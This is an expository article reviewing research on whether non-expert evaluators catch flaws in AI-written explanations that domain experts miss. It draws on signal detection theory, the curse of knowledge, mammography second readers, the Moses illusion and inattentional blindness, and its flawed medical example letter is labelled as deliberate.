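# When non-expert evaluators catch AI errors that domain experts miss

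## Experts, non-experts and what counts as catching an error

People check much of what AI systems write before anyone relies on it. For example, a doctor reads a draft letter to a patient, an editor reads a summary, and a paid rater compares two chatbot answers. Some of these readers are domain experts, who have training and practice in the subject of the output. Non-experts lack that training but may be skilled in logic, statistics, another subject or the use of AI.

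Domain experts find many errors that non-experts could not, but non-experts sometimes notice errors that experts have read past. How often this happens, and with which errors, matters for deciding who should do the checking. The European Union's AI Act requires people to oversee high-risk AI systems, but *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) still lists who is qualified to do so as an open question.

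### Three kinds of flaw

Suppose an AI system writes this for a woman who has just had surgery for breast cancer:

> The surgeon removed 12 lymph nodes from under your arm. Your nodes are positive: 3 were involved and the other 8 were not. Your doctors suggest tamoxifen, which slows the cancer by blocking a protein called HER2.

The numbers do not add up, since 3 and 8 make 11. This is an internal flaw, which a reader can find from the text alone. The sentence about the drug is false because tamoxifen blocks the estrogen receptor, and HER2 is the target of other drugs. This is an external flaw, which a reader can find only with outside knowledge. "Your nodes are positive" is true, and an oncologist would understand that the cancer has reached the lymph nodes, but a patient may well hear good news. This is a communication flaw, which means that the wording confuses or misleads its intended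 reader even though each statement is true.

An oncologist would probably see the HER2 mistake at once, while an accountant would have to look up tamoxifen to find it. Either could spot the missing node by adding up the numbers. The patient can say so if the word "positive" confuses her, but if she takes it for good news, the flaw will come to light only when somebody asks her what she thinks the sentence means.

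In *Accuracy in Patient Understanding of Common Medical Phrases*, Gotlieb, Praska and colleagues (2022) asked 215 adults without medical training at the Minnesota State Fair what common medical phrases meant. Two thirds knew that positive nodes meant the cancer had spread, but only 21% knew that an "impressive" X-ray is usually bad news. Only four people understood "occult infection" as a hidden infection, and more than that thought it had something to do with a curse. Plainer wording helped: 87% understood "Your blood culture was negative", while about 97% understood a sentence saying that there was no infection in the blood. Gotlieb and colleagues suggest that clinicians keep using such phrases because they do not recognize them as jargon. That would be a case of the curse of knowledge, the difficulty of setting aside what one knows when judging what others will understand. The study measured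 the misreadings directly but did not survey clinicians, so the suggested cause is a guess.

Real AI answers contain the same kinds of flaw, often mixed together. Martin-Boyle, Humphreys and colleagues (2026), in *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors*, had scientists put questions about their own papers to a system built on Mixtral 8x7B, a small open-weight model far behind current ones. One answer named "a central theme in all three papers" when there were four. Another expanded the "BVI" in "BVI noise" as "Boundary Value Problem" instead of blade vortex interaction, and then discussed the wrong physics. Only a specialist would see that the physics was wrong, but a reader who knows no acoustics could notice that "Boundary Value Problem" does not abbreviate to BVI. When a scientist asked how diffractive optics are made, a third answer described their properties and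 uses. The scientist found that nearly all of it was true but that none of it answered the question. Anyone who kept the question in mind also had a fair chance of noticing that it had not been answered.

### What "expert" can mean

Someone may be an expert checker because they know the subject well, check things for a living, or have read a lot of AI output. The same person does not always have all three kinds of expertise.

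Subject knowledge usually helps. In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (2026), people worked with AI agents and then answered questions about their work. Those working in their own field averaged 51% on understanding, more than twice the novices' score. Two novices, both designers, turned in complete data-analysis notebooks but scored zero. They had not realized that a label was missing from the dataset and could not explain how their own model worked. But the experts' scores had a standard deviation of 44 percentage points, so some of them also understood very little.

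Checking sources is a different skill from knowing a subject. In *Lateral Reading* (2017), Wineburg and McGrew watched 10 professional fact checkers, 10 historians with doctorates and 25 Stanford undergraduates judge live websites. One site belonged to the American College of Pediatricians, a small group that broke away from the main American pediatric association in 2002 over adoption by same-sex couples, and whose pages look like those of a neutral medical body. On a scale from 0 to 2, the fact checkers averaged 2.0 for their description of the group, the historians 0.7 and the students 0.16. The study did not select participants for their knowledge of pediatrics. The historians and students mostly stayed on the site and read it closely, while the fact checkers left almost immediately (one after eight seconds) to read about the organization elsewhere.

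The groups were small and the historians usually work with printed archives, so the exact size of the gap matters less than the method. Catching an external flaw takes outside knowledge, but the reader can look it up. A non-expert with a search engine and good habits can therefore catch some of these flaws, and a test that forbids searching won't measure this ability.

The scientists in Martin-Boyle and colleagues' study had 10 to 45 years of research experience and judged answers about papers they had written themselves. When they first read the answers, without a list of questions, one of the ten noticed invented citation details, such as false author names or page numbers. When they reread the answers with a list, eight did, by the study's count. Their knowledge of the subject was the same both times. Some of the increase probably came from reading the answers a second time, but hardly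 anyone had thought to check the references on the first reading.

Familiarity with AI output is the hardest of the three to define. The "experts" in Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, were five freelancers who often used language models for writing. Without any training, they were very good at telling AI-written articles from human ones. But identifying who wrote a text is different from finding errors in it, and the skill did not always extend to a new model. One of the five caught 87% to 100% of the AI articles from the first models tested, but only 17% of those from OpenAI's o1-pro, and none after the researchers prompted o1-pro to sound more human.

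*Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) distinguishes domain experts from "oversight experts", who are trained to detect AI failures. *Secure human oversight of AI* (2025) gives the example of a hospital where one person monitors the system's performance across many cases, while medical professionals judge single outputs. Both papers propose ways to divide the work, but neither measures what each kind of overseer catches.

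There is some evidence that experts and non-experts describe errors differently. While Martin-Boyle and colleagues were drawing up their list of error types, two scientists and a model developer labeled problems in 68 answers. They produced 49 labels, of which 20 were used by both sides, 15 only by the scientists and 14 only by the developer. The labels name types of problem, and the developer was working from the scientists' written comments, so the developer's 14 labels don't show that the scientists missed any errors. In one case, a scientist noted that an answer had left out the main test of a microphone array and called the error chronological, while the developer labeled the same answer "lacks detail" and "crucial information missing".

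Studies also differ widely in whom they count as an expert. Wineburg and McGrew mention earlier work in which the experts were members of a car enthusiasts' forum, and another study that compared graduate students in educational technology, as the experts, with first-year students. In other studies, the experts are scientists with decades of research experience. Because a graduate student can be the expert in one experiment and the novice in another, a finding that experts missed an error is hard to interpret without knowing who the experts were.

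### Hits, misses and false alarms

Flagging a flawed explanation is a hit, and failing to flag it is a miss. Flagging a sound explanation is a false alarm. The hit rate is the share of flawed explanations that a reader flags, and the false-alarm rate is the share of sound explanations that the reader flags.

A hit rate means little without a false-alarm rate, because a person who flags everything has a perfect hit rate. In Russell and colleagues' first experiment, with 30 AI-written and 30 human-written articles, four people who seldom or never used language models for writing flagged 57% of the AI articles and about 52% of the human ones, so they barely distinguished the two. The frequent users flagged 93% of the AI articles and about 4% of the human ones.

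Signal detection theory, which psychologists and statisticians developed in the 1950s, distinguishes sensitivity, or how well a reader tells flawed items from sound ones, from response bias, or how readily the reader flags any item. A hit rate reflects both. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) proposes using the theory to study how people detect errors in AI output.

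The theory treats every item as producing some amount of suspicion in the reader. Flawed items produce more on average, but the amounts vary and the two ranges overlap. The reader sets a threshold and flags whatever exceeds it. Lowering the threshold brings more hits and more false alarms together, without making the reader any better at telling the two kinds of item apart. If both ranges follow normal curves of equal width, the distance between their centers, measured in standard deviations, is

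d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

Here z converts a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve, so z(50%) is 0, z(84%) is about 1 and z(16%) is about −1. A d′ of zero means the reader cannot tell flawed work from sound work. A common measure of bias is c = −[z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)] / 2, which is negative for people who flag readily and positive for people who flag reluctantly.

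*Signal Detection Theory* (Wixted, 2026) shows why the share of correct answers cannot replace d′. In a memory test with equal numbers of old and new faces, one person recognizes 84% of the old faces and mistakes 16% of the new ones for old. For another person, these rates are 98% and 50%. The first is right 84% of the time and the second 74%, yet d′ is 2.0 for both because they differ only in how readily they say yes. By the same formula, the average rates in Russell and colleagues' experiment give a d′ of about 3.2 for the frequent users and 0.1 for the others.

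### Unique catches

An evaluator makes a unique catch by flagging a flaw that another evaluator has passed. Counting a non-expert's unique catches is not a reliable way to measure what the non-expert adds, as the following invented example shows.

In a hypothetical set of 200 AI explanations, 20 are flawed. An expert flags 80% of the flawed ones and 5% of the sound ones, producing 16 hits, 4 misses and 9 false alarms. A non-expert flags 40% of the flawed ones and 25% of the sound ones. A third reader, who knows nothing about the subject, flags 40% of all the explanations at random. The example assumes that the readers' judgments are independent, so a flaw the expert misses is neither easier nor harder than usual for the others to catch.

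| Reader | Flawed items flagged (of 20) | Sound items flagged (of 180) | d′ | Flags among the expert's 4 misses | Flags among the 171 sound items the expert passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | 16 | 9 | 2.5 | – | – |
| Non-expert | 8 | 45 | 0.4 | 1.6 | 42.8 |
| Dice | 8 | 72 | 0 | 1.6 | 68.4 |

The non-expert catches an average of 1.6 of the four errors the expert misses, but flagging answers at random with dice would catch just as many. A single case is even weaker evidence, because random flagging has an 87% chance of catching at least one of the four. Stories of laypeople catching what a specialist overlooked will therefore be plentiful whether or not laypeople can tell a flawed answer from a sound one.

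The last column shows how the non-expert differs from the dice. Among the 175 items that the expert passed, the non-expert flags 40% of the flawed ones and 25% of the sound ones, while the dice flag 40% of both. A unique catch is evidence of skill only when the non-expert flags flawed items more often than sound ones among those the expert has passed. Even then the skill may be slight. About one in 28 of the non-expert's flags on these items points to a real flaw, compared with one in 44 for the dice.

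It is convenient to assume that the expert and the non-expert miss flaws independently, but this is probably false. If the expert's four misses are subtle enough to get past anybody, the non-expert may catch none of them. If all four are errors in addition like the one about the lymph nodes, a non-expert who adds carefully may catch them all and still flag only 40% of flawed items overall. The number of unique catches to expect therefore depends on whether the two readers tend to miss the same flaws, which d′ doesn't measure. A review panel with more readers has more of these overlaps to consider.

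### Why expert misses make a poor test

The obvious way to study the question, showing a second reader errors that experts missed, favors the second reader, whoever it is. The expert's score on such a set is zero by construction, so the second reader can only match or exceed it. In the example, the non-expert catches 40% of the four flaws that the expert missed, but the expert catches 9.6 of the 12 flaws that the non-expert missed. A set of missed errors also contains no sound items, so it can't measure false alarms.

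Breast cancer screening offers a well-documented case in which software was the second reader. *Comparison of standard and double reading and computer-aided detection (CAD)* (Ciatto, Rosselli Del Turco and colleagues, 2003) examined 120 mammograms that the Florence screening program had reported as negative. Within two years, 31 of the women developed cancer. On later review, the abnormality was judged to have been clearly visible in 11 of those cases, while the other 20 showed only faint signs. The software marked the right spot in 10 of the 11 clear misses and 5 of the 20 faint ones.

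The software marked 10 of 11 cancers that radiologists had overlooked, but it also marked something on 73 of the 89 mammograms (82%) from women who stayed free of cancer. The two figures are not quite comparable, because a mark on a cancer counted only if it was in the right place, while any mark on a healthy breast counted. Still, with so many healthy cases marked, the software has not shown much ability to tell them from cancers.

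The study also had 19 radiologists read the same films without the software. They picked out the clearly visible cancers in 50% of readings and the faint ones in 22%, and recalled healthy women in 17%. They belonged to the same profession as the people who had first missed the cancers, so in half of the readings, catching a clearly visible cancer took only another look, not a different kind of knowledge. For the faint cancers, Ciatto and colleagues remark that recalling 20% to 25% of all cases at random would have done almost as well, like the dice in the example.

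The software's later results were disappointing. *Modern Breast Cancer Detection* cites a retrospective study from 2000 in which it could have cut radiologists' misses by 77%, and another study in which radiologists rejected 97.4% of its marks. By 2008, according to *Artificial Intelligence Applications in Breast Imaging*, 74% of mammograms were being read with its help, although data from community clinics between 1998 and 2002 had linked its use to lower overall accuracy. *Improved Cancer Detection Using Artificial Intelligence* describes a 2015 study of 271 radiologists and more than 300,000 patients that found no benefit. The selection of cases is probably not the whole explanation, since radiologists may also read differently when a machine has marked the film. But promising results on cancers already known to have been missed poorly predicted how the software would perform in clinics.

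### What a fair test needs

A fair comparison of experts and non-experts requires flaws that someone has established independently of both groups. If the expert's verdict is the answer key, any error that only a non-expert catches counts as a false alarm, so the experiment cannot detect the catches it was designed to find. The Florence study had an independent answer key because two years of follow-up showed who had cancer. With AI explanations, researchers can plant the flaws themselves, but planted flaws may not resemble the ones AI systems produce.

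The test also has to include items without errors. Wixted calls it a surprisingly common mistake to test people on items of only one kind. Both groups have to judge the same items, because otherwise one group may have had easier flaws to find, and nobody can tell which errors only one group caught. Where possible, the experts should read everything twice, since a non-expert's catches mean more if they exceed what the same expert finds on a second reading.

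Sample size is a further difficulty. Suppose the true rates are those of the example, with the non-expert flagging 40% of the flaws that the expert missed and 25% of the sound items that the expert passed. Detecting that difference at two standard errors requires about 50 expert misses. An expert who catches 80% of flaws has to read 250 flawed explanations to produce 50 misses, along with a similar number of sound ones, and a better expert would have to read more.

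Test conditions can also change behavior. About a quarter of the mammograms in the Florence set came from women who went on to develop cancer, far more than in ordinary screening, and the radiologists knew they were being tested. Ciatto and colleagues expected this to make them more alert and quicker to recall patients. Reviewers who know that someone has planted errors in a set of AI answers will probably read them more suspiciously than usual.

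Communication flaws need a different answer key, because whether a sentence misleads depends on who reads it. The test designer has to ask intended readers what they understood, then decide how much misunderstanding is too much. Langer and colleagues make a similar point about unfair AI decisions, where researchers have to choose a standard of fairness before they can count how many unfair decisions anyone caught. Two thirds of the people surveyed at the Minnesota State Fair understood "your nodes are positive". The test designer has to decide whether the phrase is flawed given that result, and that decision determines whether an oncologist who accepts the phrase is scored as missing an error.

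## Experiments on what knowledge does to reading and judging explanations

Gotlieb and colleagues speculated that the curse of knowledge keeps doctors using phrases that patients misread, and other researchers have tested the curse itself. A reviewer who misjudges what readers will understand may approve confusing wording. Separate experiments address whether the same reviewer also approves false statements.

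### The curse of knowledge

The term "curse of knowledge" comes from economics. Camerer, Loewenstein and Weber (1989), in *The Curse of Knowledge in Economic Settings*, asked 51 business students to predict the 1980 earnings per share of eight little-known companies, using financial reports written at the start of that year. Two months later, they gave other students the same reports with the actual earnings filled in, and paid them for accurately guessing the first group's average predictions. Since the first group had never seen the actual earnings, the second group's best strategy was to ignore those figures.

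Camerer and colleagues measured how far people failed to do so with an index:

w = (guess − first group's average prediction) / (actual earnings − first group's average prediction)

Suppose the first group predicted $3.00 and the company went on to earn $4.00. Someone who guesses that the group predicted $3.00 has a w of 0, which means no bias. A guess of $3.50 gives a w of 0.5, and a guess of $4.00 gives a w of 1, which means treating the first group as if it had known the outcome. The informed students' values of w mostly fell between 0 and 1, because their guesses were pulled toward the figure that only they knew. Another 31 students made the same guesses without seeing the actual earnings and showed no such pull.

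Experience did not reduce the bias and competition only partly removed it, although economists might expect either to remove a bias that costs people money. Thirteen of the informed students learned the right answer after every guess, but they were no less biased than 19 who got no feedback. Two other groups of nine traded an asset that paid out whatever the first group had predicted. Trading cut the bias by about half, although the difference was statistically significant for only three of the eight companies. The less biased traders seemed to know they were less biased and made slightly more than their share of the bids and offers, which may be why trading reduced the bias.

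The knowledge in the previous experiment was a single number that the students had just read. In her 1990 Stanford dissertation, Elizabeth Newton instead tested knowledge people had held for years. She asked them to tap out the rhythm of well-known songs and predict how often a listener would name the tune. They predicted about half the time, but listeners named only 3 of 120 songs. The tappers could hear the melody in their heads, while the listeners heard only a series of knocks. This is an extreme case, because a confusing sentence usually gives its reader much more information than knocking gives a listener.

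The bias can be much smaller in other tasks. Birch and Bloom (2007), in *The Curse of Knowledge in Reasoning About False Beliefs*, told students that a girl had moved her sister's violin while the sister was away, and asked where the sister would look for it. Students who knew where the violin had been moved thought it more likely that the sister would look there, at least when it was a plausible place for a violin. Ryskin and Brown-Schmidt (2014) repeated the study in seven larger experiments, could not reliably reproduce the finding, and estimated the true effect at less than half the original size.

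Hinds (1999), in *The curse of expertise*, studied a situation closer to that of a domain expert. She asked experts, intermediate users and novices to predict how long novices would need to complete a complex task. The experts made the worst predictions. They underestimated the time novices needed, and techniques meant to correct this did little to help. In a second study, Hinds controlled how much experience people had, and those with more experience again predicted worse. People with intermediate experience may therefore be better than experts at judging where a beginner will get stuck, and they are also easier to find.

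### Missing clues about other people

In *The "curse of knowledge" when predicting others' knowledge*, Tullis and Feder (2022) argue for a different cause of the curse than the natural explanation that people project their own knowledge onto others and fail to hold it back. In their first experiment, 131 students went through a set of 40 trivia questions three times. After answering each question, they saw the correct answer and estimated what percentage of other students would know it without studying. The true percentages, which came from a separate group of 100 students tested earlier, ranged from 2% to 89%.

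Between the first round and the third, the average estimate moved further from the truth, and the estimates separated hard questions from easy ones less well. Both changes were modest, at about a third of a standard deviation.

Tullis and Feder explain this by how learning changes the clues a person can use. When a student fails to answer a question on the first pass, or takes a long time over it, that is a fair sign that other people will find it hard too. By the third pass, the student has learned most of the answers, so getting one right is a poor guide to how hard it is for anyone else. If students were projecting their knowledge, they should have relied too much on their own performance, and increasingly so as they learned. They did rely on it too much in the first round, but as it became less informative, their reliance on it fell even faster than its value. In later experiments, Tullis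 and Feder got people to rely less on their own knowledge, but the estimates did not become more accurate.

The two explanations imply different remedies. If experts project, warning them should help, but Tullis and Feder cite earlier experiments in which neither warnings nor instructions to think about the other person's perspective reduced the bias. If experts lack clues, somebody has to supply those clues, as the survey at the Minnesota State Fair did for medical phrases.

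Camerer and colleagues' feedback was also a kind of clue, and it changed nothing. However, knowing how people predicted one company's earnings is little help in guessing how they will predict another's. The same could be true of wording. An oncologist who hears that patients misread "positive" still has no reason to suspect that they also misread "impressive", so evidence about readers may have to be collected phrase by phrase.

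### From misjudging readers to missing errors

These experiments concern predictions about other people, and one study suggests caution in applying them to someone who is reviewing a text. Keysar and Henly (2002), in *Speakers' overestimation of their effectiveness*, had people say ambiguous sentences while trying to convey a particular meaning. Schonwlad, in *Researchers show people overestimate ability to effectively communicate ambiguous information*, reports that the study had 40 pairs of speakers and listeners, and that in nearly half the cases where speakers thought the listener had understood them, the listener had not. But overhearers who knew what the speaker meant did not systematically overestimate the listener's understanding.

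A domain expert reviewing a letter written by an AI system is in some ways like the overhearer, because the expert knows what the sentence is supposed to mean but did not write it. Part of the bias that Keysar and Henly measured may come from the effort of trying to express something, and a reviewer would be free of that part. But other experiments suggest that reviewers are unlikely to avoid the bias entirely. Tullis and Feder mention work in which people who had not written anything themselves, but knew the meaning of an idiom or knew that a writer was being sarcastic, expected others to see it too.

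The curse of knowledge may therefore lead domain experts to overlook communication flaws, but it gives no reason to expect them to overlook false statements. An oncologist who overestimates how many patients know what tamoxifen does can still see that the letter names the wrong protein. None of the experiments above gave participants an error to find, so they don't support the claim, sometimes made in popular accounts, that the curse is a general weakness in expert judgment.

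The curse of knowledge affects people who study missed errors. Camerer and colleagues treat hindsight bias, the tendency to see past events as more predictable than they were, as a form of the curse in which the less informed person is one's earlier self. They cite a study in which medical case discussions led doctors to think that diseases had been easier to diagnose than they were. Likewise, once somebody has pointed out a flaw in an explanation, it can seem that any careful reader should have seen it, so an "obvious" error that an expert missed often became obvious only later. Hindsight may be one reason reviewers in the Florence mammography study classed as clearly visible some cancers that radiologists new to the cases often missed.

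### Filling in missing steps

Knowledge leads more directly to missed flaws when readers use it to fill gaps in an explanation. For example, an explanation might say, "The patient is on warfarin, so she should not take ibuprofen for her back." A pharmacist knows that the two drugs together raise the risk of serious bleeding, and may supply this link without noticing that the sentence leaves it out. A reader with no medical training can't tell why taking warfarin is a reason to avoid ibuprofen. The pharmacist is the better judge of whether the advice is right, but may miss a gap in the explanation that the other reader would flag.

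Knowledgeable readers do seem to fill such gaps, and they can benefit from it. In *Are Good Texts Always Better?*, McNamara, Kintsch and colleagues (1996) gave schoolchildren different versions of a science text, some of which left out the connections between ideas. Children who knew little about the subject understood more when the text spelled out the connections. Those who knew more did better on questions requiring deeper understanding when they read the text with gaps, apparently because they had to work out the connections themselves. However, the children were not reviewing the text, and the experiment did not test whether they noticed the gaps.

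Mathematics offers a closer test, because checking a proof means checking that each line follows from what came before. Students often do this badly. Selden and Selden (2003), in *Validations of Proofs Considered as Texts*, gave eight undergraduates four arguments that other students had written as proofs of the same theorem. At first, the undergraduates correctly judged whether an argument was a proof less than half the time, but they improved as they reread the arguments in response to the interviewers' questions.

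Inglis and Alcock (2012), in *Expert and Novice Approaches to Reading Mathematical Proofs*, recorded the eye movements of 12 mathematicians and 18 first-year students as they checked short proofs. The students spent a larger share of their time on surface features such as formulas. The mathematicians looked back and forth between neighboring lines more often, which suggests they were trying to work out the unstated reason for each step. Readers who fill gaps deliberately in this way may discover that a step has no valid reason, because they look for one instead of supplying it automatically.

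Even so, the mathematicians sometimes disagreed about whether a short proof was valid. Inglis, Mejia-Ramos and colleagues (2013) followed this up in *On Mathematicians' Different Standards When Evaluating Elementary Proofs* by asking 109 research mathematicians to judge a single argument from undergraduate calculus. The mathematicians disagreed substantially, and applied mathematicians accepted the argument more often than pure mathematicians did. The researchers then showed those who had accepted it an objection that other mathematicians had raised, but most kept to their verdict.

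If they had overlooked the gap, more of them should have changed their minds when someone pointed it out. Many seem to have considered the gap harmless, perhaps because they knew how to fill it. In such cases, an expert and a non-expert can see the same missing step and disagree about whether it is a flaw. So a test of gap-filling would have to settle beforehand how much an explanation must spell out, and for whom.

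False alarms are another problem. Almost every explanation skips steps, and a reader without subject knowledge cannot easily tell whether a specialist could fill them in. A reader who flags every gap will catch the invalid steps but will also flag many sound explanations written for a more knowledgeable audience. None of these studies compared experts' and non-experts' rates of hits and false alarms for missing steps.

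### Whether experts know when they have not understood

Readers usually stop examining a passage once they believe they understand it. If domain experts are worse than others at noticing gaps in their own understanding, they may stop too soon.

The best-known evidence for this comes from Glenberg and Epstein (1987), *Inexpert calibration of comprehension*. They recruited 70 people at the University of Wisconsin who had taken at least two university courses in physics or music theory. Over two days, each participant read 32 single-paragraph texts, half on each subject, that each stated a central principle. After each day's reading, participants rated how confident they were that they could judge a statement based on each text's principle. They then marked such a statement true or false.

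Calibration of comprehension is the match between a reader's confidence and their later performance. Glenberg and Epstein measured it with a statistic called gamma. For each reader, gamma is based on the pairs of texts where the reader was more confident about one text and answered only one correctly. It is the share of those pairs in which the reader was more confident about the text they got right, minus the share in which they were more confident about the text they got wrong. Gamma would be 1 for perfect insight and 0 for none. It averaged 0.06 for the music texts and 0.02 for the physics texts, neither distinguishable from zero.

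For the physics texts, gamma fell as the number of physics courses rose. The fitted equation was

gamma = 0.37 − 0.02 × (music courses) − 0.12 × (physics courses)

It predicts a gamma of 0.32 for someone with no physics courses and an average number of music courses. That person would be more confident about the text they had understood better in about two thirds of pairs. For someone who had also taken the average number of physics courses, about two and a half, it predicts 0.02, which is close to chance. Students with more physics courses answered more questions correctly, but they seemed to have no sense of which texts they had misunderstood.

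Glenberg and Epstein suggest that these students rated their own ability in physics instead of their understanding of each paragraph. To test this, they replaced each person's 32 ratings with two numbers, one per subject, based only on the courses the person had taken. Across all the texts, the calculated ratings predicted performance as well as the real ones, with a gamma of 0.22 against 0.20. Readers' confidence was much more informative when they rated how sure they were of an answer they had just given. Gamma rose to 0.42 for music and 0.36 for physics, and had no clear relation to the courses they had taken. This gives some reason to have reviewers use an explanation, for example by working out what follows from it, before asking them whether it makes sense.

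The finding about physics courses is much better known than it deserves to be. Jee, Wiley and Griffin (2006), in *Expertise and the Illusion of Comprehension*, counted more than 100 citations of the claim that expertise or familiarity harms this kind of judgment, and knew of no replication. They also noted that Glenberg and Epstein had shown that physics courses were related differently to gamma for physics texts than for music texts, but had not tested whether the relation for physics texts differed from zero, which is what people cite the study for. Glenberg and Epstein did not report how well their equation fitted the data, and music courses showed no comparable pattern. The test had only one true-or-false question per text at the point where confidence was measured, so luck strongly influenced each score.

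Jee and colleagues then ran a modified version with baseball. Their 98 students read five texts about baseball and five on general topics. For each text, they predicted how many of five questions they would get right, and later answered the questions. A 45-item quiz measured what they knew about baseball.

| How baseball knowledge related to | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Score on the baseball texts | 0.61 |
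| Predicted score on the baseball texts | 0.54 |
| Telling which texts they had understood better | −0.08 (not significant) |
| Closeness of predicted scores to actual scores | 0.25 |

Students who knew more about baseball understood more, expected to understand more, and predicted their scores more accurately. But they were no better or worse at telling which texts they had understood best. The correlation between knowledge and this ability was −0.08. With 98 people, that is compatible with anything from a slight benefit to a modest harmful effect (a correlation of about −0.27). Jee and colleagues report that knowledge explained less than 0.1% of the variation in this ability, but squaring the correlation gives about 0.6%. The error doesn't affect their conclusion, and finding it takes only arithmetic.

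Taking a few physics courses or loving baseball hardly makes someone a domain expert, so neither study is much evidence about professionals. Somewhat better evidence suggests that knowledge makes people too confident in what they can explain. In a 1981 study that Glenberg and Epstein describe, undergraduates ranked their knowledge of 12 subjects and then took a short test on each. They scored higher in the subjects they ranked higher, but were also more confident in their wrong answers in those subjects.

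A related effect is the illusion of explanatory depth, in which people think they understand how something like a zipper works until they have to explain it. Fisher and Keil (2016) tested whether expertise protects against this illusion. They asked people to rate how well they could explain various topics, had them write full explanations, and then asked for new ratings. More educated people accurately judged their grasp of generally familiar topics, but they overestimated how well they could explain topics from the subject they had studied at college. A further experiment suggested that this was because they had not realized how much detail they had forgotten since their studies.

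Again, having majored in a subject years ago is different from practicing in it now, and a specialist who explains the same mechanism every week has had less chance to forget it. The finding matters more for reviewers who trained in a broad field and are now checking a part of it they last studied as students. A cardiologist reading an AI explanation of kidney disease may feel more confident than is justified. Fisher and Keil tested only whether such people overrate their own explanations, not whether they miss more errors.

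### False details in a familiar subject

Experiments that plant false statements directly test whether people miss errors, and domain knowledge helps people catch errors in these experiments. When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, most people answer "two", although they know Noah built it. Erickson and Mattson described this Moses illusion in 1981. It depends on the wrong name being similar to the right one, and people notice the error if the question is about Nixon instead.

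Cantor and Marsh (2017), in *Expertise effects in the Moses illusion*, tested the illusion on graduate students in biology and history. The students answered questions on both subjects and had to watch for errors in the questions. One asked in which US state the forty-niners were searching for oil, though they were looking for gold. Because every student worked on both subjects, Cantor and Marsh could compare each group's performance inside and outside its own field, so general carefulness or intelligence could not easily explain a difference.

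The students missed fewer errors in their own field than in the other one, and were less likely to repeat the false details later. But they still missed some, even when the researchers bolded and underlined the false words, so they were probably not just skipping over them. Cantor and Marsh conclude that people often judge whether a statement roughly fits what they know, without retrieving the exact fact. This shortcut usually works, and even experts use it.

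Cantor and Marsh's experiment is the clearest evidence here that people read past external flaws they have the knowledge to catch, but it doesn't show that non-experts do better. A biologist who has never heard of the forty-niners has nothing to compare "oil" with. Non-experts could do better only by taking a step that experts skip, such as looking up every factual claim because none of them seems familiar. Wineburg and McGrew's fact checkers had a similar habit with websites, but Cantor and Marsh did not test it.

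### Irrelevant detail that makes an explanation sound better

Knowledge can also protect people from being impressed by irrelevant information. In *The Seductive Allure of Neuroscience Explanations*, Weisberg, Keil and colleagues (2008) gave people descriptions of psychological findings, each followed by an explanation. For one finding, the curse of knowledge, the good explanation said that people struggle to switch their point of view and mistakenly project their own knowledge onto others. The bad one said that people make more mistakes when they judge what others know, which only restates the finding. In half of the cases, the researchers added a remark about brain scans and the frontal lobes that contributed nothing to the reasoning.

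Eighty-one people without training in neuroscience rated the explanations on a scale from −3 to 3. Without the remark about the brain, they rated the good explanations about 0.9 on average and the bad ones about −0.7, so they could tell the two apart. The remark raised the average for the bad explanations to about 0.2 and left the average for the good ones almost unchanged. Twenty-two students in an introductory cognitive neuroscience course were also more satisfied with bad explanations when they mentioned the brain, even after a semester of teaching. Forty-eight experts did not think better of the bad explanations when neuroscience was added, and they thought worse of the good ones.

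Later studies have repeated the result for non-experts. In four experiments with 385 college students, Fernandez-Duque, Evans and colleagues (2015) found that superfluous neuroscience made both good and bad explanations more appealing. Adding pictures of brain scans to the text did not increase the effect. Hopkins, Weisberg and Taylor (2016) found that people also preferred explanations in other sciences when these contained irrelevant information from a more fundamental science, such as chemistry in an explanation of a biological process. These replications make the effect on laypeople fairly secure, but the original evidence on experts comes from a smaller group.

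A circular explanation has an internal flaw, one that a reader can find from the text alone. Nobody needs to know neuroscience to see that "people misjudge others' knowledge because they make mistakes about others' knowledge" explains nothing, and the untrained readers mostly saw this when the sentence stood alone. Once the explanation mentioned frontal lobes, they had to decide whether that part mattered, which was easier for people who knew the subject. Experts can therefore have an advantage even on internal flaws, because technical material can hide these flaws from non-experts who would otherwise have caught them.

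### What this predicts for each kind of flaw

The letter to the breast cancer patient contained one flaw of each kind. The experiments suggest that patients, or perhaps people with a little medical knowledge, can judge whether "your nodes are positive" is clear to patients better than an oncologist can. The oncologist is still the best person to check the sentence about tamoxifen. But some oncologists will probably fail to notice "HER2" because it is a familiar term in breast cancer treatment, as Moses is a familiar name from the Bible.

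It is harder to predict who would catch the miscounted lymph nodes. A busy specialist might plausibly skip the arithmetic because the rest of the sentence looks normal, while someone who finds the medicine hard to follow might focus on the numbers. None of these experiments compared experts and non-experts on this kind of slip. The closest is Weisberg and colleagues' test with circular explanations, where the experts did better.

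## Experiments on what skilled observers fail to see

An oncologist who overlooks the miscounted lymph nodes has missed something in plain view. Psychologists have studied this kind of failure mostly with pictures and videos. Inattentional blindness is the failure to notice something unexpected but fully visible while paying attention to something else. In the best-known demonstration, Simons and Chabris (1999) asked people to count the passes in a basketball video, and about half did not notice a person in a gorilla suit walking through the game.

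Hults, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Inattentional blindness in medicine*, count a miss as inattentional blindness only if the object was entirely unexpected and people could do their task without noticing it. Someone who knows that an odd object may appear will keep some attention free for it, so a miss must have another cause. Hults and colleagues expect experience to help people find things they are deliberately watching for, but it may not help with things that nobody is watching for. Talent may not help with those either, since a meta-analysis of 38 articles found that standard tests of attention and reasoning hardly predict who notices unexpected objects.

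### Gorillas in medical scans

Drew, Võ and Wolfe (2013) tested whether medical training keeps people from missing things they aren't looking for. They had 24 radiologists search five stacks of lung scans for nodules, small growths that may be cancerous. The last stack also contained a picture of a gorilla, 48 times the size of an average nodule. Twenty of the radiologists missed it, although eye tracking showed that more than half of those 20 had looked straight at it.

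Drew and colleagues also tested 25 people without medical training, and all of them missed the gorilla. The radiologists therefore did slightly better than the novices, and they found more nodules too. Only four people noticed the gorilla, which Hults and colleagues think is too few to show whether expertise matters. If training made no difference, all four would still be radiologists about one time in 20.

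Hults and colleagues describe a much larger study that compared levels of experience but had no lay group. In an online survey, 699 anesthesiologists and residents looked at a chest X-ray with a gorilla's head hidden in the shadow of the heart. Only 34 reported it. The rate was 5.4% among people with up to five years of experience and 2.7% among those with 16 or more, but only two people in the more experienced group reported the gorilla.

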